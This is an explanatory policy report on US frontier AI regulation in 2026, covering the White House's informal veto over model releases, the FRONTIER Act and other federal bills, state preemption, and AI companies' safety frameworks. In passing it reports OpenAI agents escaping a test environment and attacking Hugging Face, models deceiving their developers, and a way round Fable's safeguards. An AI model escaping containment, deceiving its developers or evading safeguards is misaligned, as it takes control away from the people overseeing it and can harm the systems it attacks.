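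On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one of them is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. One of the government's grounds for withholding it was the exemption for classified information. That is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August, unless part of the document is classified or the government classified it later.

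### Is this licensing?

Three of the best-known critics make roughly the same argument despite their very different politics. Adam Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Ball helped shape Trump's AI policy, and Juan Londoño writes for the libertarian Cato Institute.

1. The government can keep a frontier model off the market.
2. Developers know this, so they wait for approval before a release.
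3. A developer that refuses a government request can expect to suffer for it.
4. Approval is therefore a condition of release in practice, whatever the order says.

Fable's withdrawal shows that the government can take a model off the market, at least for a few weeks. Even if a court later found the letter illegal, the model would already have been offline.

The evidence that developers wait for approval comes mainly from OpenAI. Altman's announcement, which came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, strongly suggests that the limited launch was not the company's own preference. Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model in July. But a company might cooperate for other reasons, such as to influence the framework while officials were still writing it. The two known cases in which the government held up a model also occurred before the framework was finished.

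*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) predicts retaliation against companies that refuse to submit to tests. But Anthropic had not refused. By its own account, it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the government. According to Sacks, it refused a later request to fix the model or withdraw it. Cooperating with the tests therefore didn't protect the company from punishment, which may worry developers more than a penalty for skipping them would.

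The government says participation is voluntary. The order disclaims licensing, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, read it as giving officials no veto over launches and leaving developers in control of their release dates. OpenAI agreed to the government's request. In Anthropic's case, the Commerce Department used a separate law to restrict foreign access after a specific security warning.

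This answer is accurate about the order but doesn't settle the argument. The disclaimer limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce can therefore send another letter under export law while the framework remains voluntary, and a company deciding whether to agree to a "voluntary" delay has to consider that possibility.

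The government's power over model releases is closer to an informal veto than to licensing. It has used that veto once by order and once by request. Someone applying for a driver's license knows what the test covers and can appeal if the state refuses. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows the requirements for releasing a model. Londoño thinks this makes the arrangement worse than an FDA for AI, because the FDA at least has an established process and has to decide on technical grounds.

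### Developers that don't want to take part

Other critics think the framework is too weak. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that voluntary review can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". That developer might be reckless, controlled by a foreign adversary, or willing to cooperate today but not later. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Semafor reported that companies that officials did not brief may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

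The same arrangement can be both too coercive and too weak because the government has much more power over some developers than others. Anthropic serves hundreds of millions of people from servers it controls, so the government can stop the service with a letter. A developer that publishes its weights can't recall them, and export rules exempt software that is already widely available.

Leaving out open models is probably the framework's biggest gap. If an open model had the hacking skills of Mythos, its developer couldn't monitor users or withdraw the model after finding a problem, so a review before release would matter more than it does for a closed model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. That is fair, since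 Chinese companies are unlikely to hand their models to the NSA, but it doesn't explain why American open models are exempt. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials were already considering adding open models the day after the August meeting.

The benchmark also covers only cyberattacks. These are a practical place to start because testers can check fairly objectively whether a model found and exploited a software flaw, while experts disagree about how to measure whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. But a model that is excellent at virology and mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold. Biden's reporting rules covered weapons and the evasion of human control as well as cyberattacks. The reported text of Trump's framework mentions national-security risks more broadly, so reviewers may look at other dangers too, but the order requires a test only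 for hacking.

### The five tasks

The executive branch is strong on some of the tasks where California has been weakest.

| Task | Record in 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Weak: a classified benchmark for hacking ability | Developers don't know what would make a model acceptable |
| Seeing what developers do | Partial: early access to models from companies that cooperate | Companies can decline, and the public sees very little |
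| Verifying claims | Promising: government experts can run their own tests | Narrow focus on cyberattacks, with few published results |
| Ordering corrections | Strong in practice: Anthropic withdrew two models within hours | Doubtful legal basis |
| Responding to incidents | Partial: a new center coordinates repairs to software | No public reporting of AI incidents |

The government has made its testing harder for outsiders to judge. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarized. Californians can at least compare a company's promises with its published documents, but nobody outside the federal process can make a similar check with the NSA's benchmark.

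The White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the new center for software repairs, on 14 July to collect reports of software flaws and decide which to fix first. It could help after a cyberattack, but the White House hasn't said which companies are taking part or on what terms. GOLD EAGLE also depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That law lapsed for about six weeks in 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods.

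The framework has no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026). If AI agents escaped from a company's test environment again, neither the framework nor SB 53, as California interprets it, would necessarily require the company to tell the public.

### Speed, secrecy and the next president

The main advantage of executive action is speed. Commerce got two models withdrawn in an evening, while California had still not fixed its incident-reporting rules four months after the Hugging Face attack. Acting that fast may have prevented attacks if Fable's flaw was as serious as Sacks said, but if Anthropic was right, a huge number of people lost a useful product over a minor problem. Federal testers can also use classified information that states do not control.

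Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the benchmark could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, or show attackers which abilities worry the government most. Hiding the procedure is much harder to justify. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The government could publish who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can object without revealing any test questions.

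Secrecy also makes favoritism harder to detect. Trusted partners get powerful models before their competitors, and the public doesn't know who those partners are or whether they include allied governments. Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, early access before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nothing in the published rules would prevent it.

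Anthropic had particular reason to suspect bad faith. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and after the June letter Hegseth celebrated having "kicked" the company out of his building. The government reportedly had no plans then to control other models with similar abilities. But officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and Commerce restored Anthropic's models while the Pentagon case continued. This looks more like improvisation than a campaign against one company, though the decision could still have been unfair.

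The process also depends heavily on which officials take part. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross clashing in June over how to respond to AI, while several experienced advisers were leaving. There may also be too few staff to handle the reviews. Before Trump signed the order, Chilson pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, 30-day reviews would often overlap.

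The next president could revoke Executive Order 14409 in January 2029, as Trump revoked Biden's order. But export law doesn't depend on the order, so unless Congress or a court intervenes, a later president could end the voluntary reviews and still send a developer a letter like the one Anthropic received. Members of Congress have introduced bills to give some of these powers a firmer legal basis, and Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent statute.

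## What would a federal law change?

A federal law on frontier AI could give officials a clear legal way to stop a dangerous model. In June 2026, they stopped one by stretching export rules. A federal law would also settle how much states may demand of developers. Congress hasn't passed one. The most developed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside audits and let the Commerce Department suspend a model for weeks at a time. In return, California, New York and Illinois would have to give up most of their own frontier AI rules.

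Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so from January they will decide which bills get a vote. To pass one, they will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and, in practice, President Trump's signature.

### How Congress tried to override state laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules to Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The budget bill was attractive because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where opponents can hold up most other bills until 60 senators vote to end debate.

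But the Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to budget matters. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, according to Mondaq's *Trump Signs EO on AI Cybersecurity and Senate Floats New Approach*. Negotiators then shortened the moratorium to five years. That deal collapsed when one of them, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn, turned against it. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

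Republican leaders next tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December 2025, and Trump signed his order against state AI laws days later. In March 2026, White House advisers sent Congress four pages of recommendations. They asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator.

The moratorium would have replaced state laws with almost nothing, which made it easy to oppose. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported it, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a different bill and persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her. Their bill would replace state safety rules with federal ones.

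### The main proposals

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text that lawmakers publish to get comments before they introduce a bill. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) presented the draft as an answer to the White House's call for a federal standard. The 269-page draft also covered education, jobs and research.

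Seven weeks later they introduced the frontier part separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees on 23 July, and neither had acted on it by September. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the current Congress. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

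Senate Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on the bill's terms in September, when the senators had not published any text.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Senate draft (September) |
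|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditor every six months | Yearly audit; for the very largest, continuing assessment by a licensed auditor | Disputed |
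| Power to stop a model | Only through a court | Commerce can suspend it for 45 or 90 days | Government can block a release; developer can sue |
| Office in charge | CAISI | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Not public |
| Maximum fine | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not public |
| Effect on state law | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Blocks state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws |

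The details of the two House texts come mainly from the office of a sponsor, Representative Trahan, which wrote a *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft and another (2026) of the July bill.

The July bill bases its audit requirement on what a company spends as well as what it earns. A company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development in three years would have to hire an auditor under Illinois law and the June draft, but not under the July bill. A company that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion over the same period would need an auditor only under the July bill. Spending is probably the better sign of danger, because a developer pays to train a powerful model before earning anything from it. But a laboratory with no products would not need an audit, however much it spent.

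Both House texts would also close the gap in California law that let OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face go unreported. The June draft does not require an incident to have hurt anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, but it leaves out models that deceive their developers. The July bill covers deception, and its summary lists "loss of control" and unauthorized access to model weights without requiring an injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, so it would very likely have had to report the attack.

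Senator Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would place a duty of care on developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. A company with a duty of care has to take reasonable precautions, and a court can hold it responsible for failing to do so, even if it broke no specific rule. The Senate negotiators want a similar duty aimed at catastrophic risks. A duty of care is flexible, but a developer may not learn what counts as reasonable until after something has gone wrong.

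The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act in the House focuses on shutting AI systems down. Supporters call it a basic safety mechanism for AI agents that act on their own, and one argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* from Representative Lieu's office.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover existing systems.

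### How Commerce could suspend a model

The July bill contains the most complete procedure for stopping a model. It would work like this:

1. The Secretary of Commerce concludes that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. A licensed auditor who reaches the same conclusion must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.
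2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order expires after 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

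An order could stop a company from training a model, using it internally, or releasing it. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy.

If the July bill had been law in June 2026, when Commerce made Anthropic withdraw Fable, the company would have had written reasons, a hearing and an end date for the order. But Commerce might not have been able to act at all under the bill. Officials were worried about a method of getting around Fable's safeguards, and it's unclear whether this threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in damage within days.

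The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should make informal vetoes rarer, but a future Secretary could still send another export-control letter and give a different reason for it, such as the risk that a foreign military would use the model. If Congress wants to end the practice described earlier as de facto licensing, it will probably have to amend export law too.

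The Senate draft would let the government block a model before release. That would prevent harm that an emergency order could only limit, especially for open models, which nobody can recall. Officials would also have to judge models that haven't hurt anyone yet, so the standard they apply matters a great deal. Negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

### Who would run it?

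Under the June draft, CAISI, which now has no power to regulate, would license auditors, set their qualifications and refer violations to the attorney general. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, authorizes $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers.

The draft has two weaknesses on this point. The section that sets up the center expires after three years, so developers could still be required to hire licensed auditors when no office exists to license them. Another clause protects information that companies give the center and bars any government from using it to regulate them. A developer could argue that this clause covers the audit results that enforcement depends on.

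The July bill would move the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing auditors. But *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions section. The sponsors' summary lists no budget for the office.

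The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. The Constitution allows that only for "inferior" officers, who work under a superior's supervision. A developer could challenge the first regulations by arguing that the Under Secretary has too much independent power. Another LessWrong post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws when the federal version might not survive review. Congress could remove most of this risk with a few clearer sentences.

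Who writes the rules matters because the laws are vague. The Illinois law sets few detailed standards for auditors, and the companies they audit pay their fees. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause those companies the least trouble. A licensing office could stop this by setting minimum requirements for an audit and revoking the licenses of auditors who ignore them.

The office would also have to replace an incentive that the bill removes. Bullock thinks that under Illinois law, only the uncertain prospect of lawsuits would eventually deter companies from hiring a lenient auditor. The July bill would protect licensed auditors from most suits over harms they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). The main deterrent to careless auditing would then be the risk of losing the license.

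All this assumes that the Commerce Department wants to enforce the law, but its Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock argues that Congress should create the legal powers anyway, because building expertise takes years and a government that waits for a crisis will start too late. That seems right, as long as the states can continue their own work while a reluctant department gets ready.

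### The Illinois audit under a floor and under a ceiling

The Illinois audit, due to start in 2028, will check only whether a developer follows its own framework. A federal floor would let Illinois keep the audit, while a federal ceiling would block it if it went beyond what federal law required.

If Congress had passed the June draft on 1 July 2027, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for the next three years. Most of what the Illinois auditor checks, such as how a company tests a model before release, counts as development, so Illinois would almost certainly lose its audit before it began.

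The federal audit that replaced it would be tougher. Each large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor by 1 July 2028 and every six months after that. The auditor would also judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, and CAISI could order extra audits after an incident. The Illinois attorney general could ask for the reports and sue over violations.

The draft's drawback would appear later, if a state wanted stricter rules. For example, the audits might turn out in 2029 to miss dangerous behavior because auditors only read documents, and Illinois legislators might want auditors to run their own tests on each model. Because the draft sets a ceiling on state rules, Illinois would have to wait until July 2030 or persuade Congress to act. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was referring to this problem when he called the draft a "federal ceiling",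 as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

If the same draft were a floor, Illinois could add its testing rule in 2029. Until then, a developer might need only one audit, because Illinois officials can accept a federal standard whose audits are at least as strict as the state's. The risk of paying for duplicate audits is therefore a weak argument for a ceiling here, though it would be stronger if many states added their own tests.

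The July bill would require large developers to have their compliance audited every year, much as in Illinois. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed auditor to judge their safeguards. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in auditing, transparency or incident reporting, and the sponsors' summary gives no end date for this ban. Illinois therefore could not add its testing rule in 2029 or even in 2035.

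A state might argue in court that the word "new" exempts laws already in force. The sponsors clearly intend otherwise, because their summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets.

A ceiling can also displace laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down part of a California law that banned the sale of certain meat, because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which only the federal government could do. Bullock expects courts to use the same reasoning to find that the June draft displaces any state law that companies can obey only by changing how they develop a model. He lists a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material among those the draft would almost certainly displace.

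The sponsors narrowed the bill's preemption of state law in July. It now applies only to subjects that the bill itself regulates, and leaves states free to protect children and to regulate how people use AI. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had objected to the June draft's preemption and now supports the bill, according to Representative Trahan's office.

But the sponsors also dropped the June draft's protection for employees who report violations of federal AI law, leaving the July bill with no whistleblower protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* lists this among the bill's main faults. State protections might survive, because the preemption clause doesn't mention whistleblowers, but New York's frontier law has none.

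### The votes after the midterms

Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote on 19 November that Democrats could hold up to 56 of the Senate's 100 seats after wins in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. Wilkins (2026) writes in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that the incoming Democrats are already preparing a series of bills to regulate the technology industry.

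With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. With every member voting, that means 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans, and 290 representatives, including 72 Republicans if Democrats held a bare majority of 218. These numbers assume that every Democrat votes for the bill, which is doubtful because some want a ban on superintelligence and others want yearly audits.

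A budget bill would again avoid the 60-vote requirement. But audits and emergency orders regulate companies rather than change the budget, so the Byrd Rule would probably remove them, and Trump could veto what was left.

A defense or spending bill is more promising, because a president who vetoes one also blocks money he wants. He might veto it anyway, as Trump did with the annual defense bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode that veto with votes from both parties. The June draft also included an extension to 2035 of the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, which could help a larger bill pass.

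Democrats don't yet agree on how to write a law. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico asked for a bipartisan select committee on AI in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper repeated the idea in his November letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader. He wants the new committee to complement the existing ones.

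A select committee could combine work that several committees now divide. It could also cause delays, because it would need new staff and could send bills to the Senate floor only if the Senate gave it that power. The existing committees already have draft texts. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were still debating the best way to set guardrails quickly.

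The parties are closer on safety rules than on how much power states should have. Hickenlooper's list for the next majority leader includes outside evaluation of models, protection against cyber and biological risks, and possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement. Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also want audits and incident reports. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana cited the OpenAI agents' escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

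Preemption is harder to settle. Trump wants it, and many Democrats have fought it. The Democratic House AI Commission complained that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". A bill without any preemption would probably need enough votes to override a veto. A bill that preempts as much state law as the June draft would lose many Democrats. Any law passed before 2029 will therefore probably resemble the July bill, which would bar stricter state rules on a narrow set of subjects, unless a serious accident changes what Trump will sign.

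Senate negotiators also disagree about who should test the models. Klobuchar has said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He will lose the chair in January, and Democrats will set the committee's schedule.

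### Polls, money and industry

Most Americans want some kind of AI regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent said the country should establish AI safety guardrails and 74 percent said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A majority that large must include most Republicans. But someone who wants "guardrails" could support anything from a published safety framework to Sanders's ban, and the figure does little to help Congress decide whether states should keep their laws.

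The AI industry is funding both sides of the preemption debate. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favors a single national standard over state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. A member of Congress who votes for a strict law can therefore expect campaign support as well as attacks.

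Spending on issues can matter as much as spending on elections. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads in Massachusetts in June urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. She narrowed the preemption clause over the next seven weeks, though many other groups had asked for the same thing.

Trade groups worry more about the audits. Roll Call reported that NetChoice generally supported the June draft but called its auditing regime "aggressive" and feared for companies' trade secrets. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed parts of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill has had a warmer reception. In *What They’re Saying*, from Representative Trahan's office, Bullock calls it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". He also expects passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift".

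### A light law, a strong law or no law

Supporters of a light law want Congress to require disclosure and audits but leave technical standards out of the statute. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that today's criteria will soon be wrong for new models, and that models may stop being the right thing to regulate. The threshold of 10^26 training operations supports this argument because it is already a loose guide to how dangerous a model is. Under the July bill, officials could raise the threshold by regulation, but the summary gives them no power to lower it, so they could not extend the law to a dangerous model that took fewer operations to train.

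A light law is weak because it relies on private auditors, who barely exist yet. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants the government to do the audits at first and gradually hand them over if a healthy private market develops. Officials would keep the power to step in if private auditors failed. The group would accept only narrow preemption of state law, with conditions.

Federal testing would suit dangers that only testers with classified information can judge, such as help with nuclear weapons. But the government is short of qualified people too. Requiring a federal test for every model could delay releases for months without making the models much safer. It may make sense to use government testers for the few dangers that involve secrets, and licensed auditors for the rest.

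The main argument against passing a federal law now is that the states are already acting. They have passed three frontier laws while Congress has passed none, and California may soon strengthen its own. A weak federal law with a ceiling could end that work and stay in place for years, because Congress seldom returns to a subject quickly. Bullock fears locking in "a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework", so he judged that the June draft would do more harm than good. A temporary ceiling offers only partial protection, since Congress can extend it.

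If Congress does nothing, the executive branch will keep deciding cases one at a time, on doubtful legal authority, and publish very little about them. State laws can't stop this, because the president doesn't need the states' permission to use export controls. Bullock considers this serious enough that he urged critics to improve the June draft or write an alternative.

The argument for waiting is strong against the June draft but weaker against the July bill, which mostly replaces the state rules it overrides. The biggest remaining problem is timing. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary's first rules would be due by 28 December, but they could be late. Commerce missed its March 2026 deadline for the much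 easier task of listing "onerous" state AI laws, and it never finalized its 2024 reporting rule for frontier developers. Congress could avoid a gap by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal rule takes effect.

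## How much can companies govern themselves?

AI companies can restrain themselves when caution requires little sacrifice, or when staff, customers and courts reward it. They do worse when a rival can gain from their caution. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, so voluntary restraint does happen. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made some of their safety promises depend on what other developers do. Outside reviewers can criticize the companies publicly but can't order them to change anything.

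### From a danger to a release decision

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar documents. Several had promised to at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

Most frameworks follow the same four steps. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) works roughly like this:

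1. The company sets a threshold. Anthropic's is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
2. Testers look for that ability. They might compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model's help.
3. If the model has the ability, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers (separate programs that catch dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights.
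4. Executives decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say. The board and an outside trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

The company has a lot of discretion at every step, and some thresholds are hard to measure. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI models that do AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years of normal progress in one year. If models normally improve ninefold in a year (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), they would have to improve 81-fold in a year to meet that definition. No single test can measure that, so the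 company has to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### How the three frameworks compare

OpenAI has rated its recent models under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, although it published a separate framework for legal purposes in May 2026. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
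|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control |
| After a model crosses a threshold | Keep at least the current safeguards against weapons; report the remaining risk | Safeguards before release, and for the highest level also during development | Review of the safety case before release |
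| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking skills, two months before Trump signed his order on frontier models. Companies can write frameworks that require little, but they can also be more careful than their frameworks require.

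### Promises that changed

Anthropic made the largest change on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the RSP. Earlier versions implied that the company would stop developing a model if it couldn't keep the risk acceptably low. Williams and Freund list what it removed or weakened:

- It dropped the pause commitment.
- It stopped promising security strong enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its weights, and now only recommends this for the whole industry.
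- It replaced its two thresholds for automated AI research with one, close to the higher of the two.

The timing of the last change looks bad. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold, which was the ability to do a junior researcher's work. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a full case that it had the risks under control. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later.

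Anthropic says that one careful company can't make the world safe, and that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also argued that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could trigger a pause. In place of the promises it dropped, the company now publishes a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding and, every three to six months, a report on its overall risks that covers some models it uses only internally. It also says it can still pause whenever it thinks this is right.

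In April 2025, OpenAI reserved a similar freedom: it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to say so publicly if it does and to check that the overall risk doesn't rise much. The same revision of its framework dropped persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks, and harmful manipulation returned only in the May 2026 version. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It still expanded its framework that September, adding manipulation and reviews of some models before large-scale internal use.

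Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's new policy but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both views seem right. The new document is probably a better guide to what Anthropic will do, but someone who joined the company because of the pause commitment has no way to enforce it.

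State law doesn't do much to hold Anthropic to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), because the company meets its duties under California's SB 53 through a separate compliance document. California would therefore have a hard time fining Anthropic for breaking only the RSP, unless the company had misled the public about it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to other projects, including alignment, which aims to make models reliably do what their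 developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

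The delay seems to have a much smaller effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods from November until the run starts in January.

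The group rates another of Anthropic's experiments more highly. In it, Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This directly slows the process in which AI helps build better AI.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up while AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
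| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. But even if the exact numbers are wrong, the comparison suggests that a short recurring limit on research can do more than a single long delay to training.

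Delaying dangerous capabilities by days is also only part of what Anthropic says it wanted. If thieves could have stolen the model in November and can't in January, the six-week delay was worthwhile even if those capabilities arrive almost as soon. Outsiders would need to see the company's security before and after to know whether it improved that much. So the delay is good evidence that a leading developer will accept some commercial cost for safety, but weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would stop for a year.

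### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

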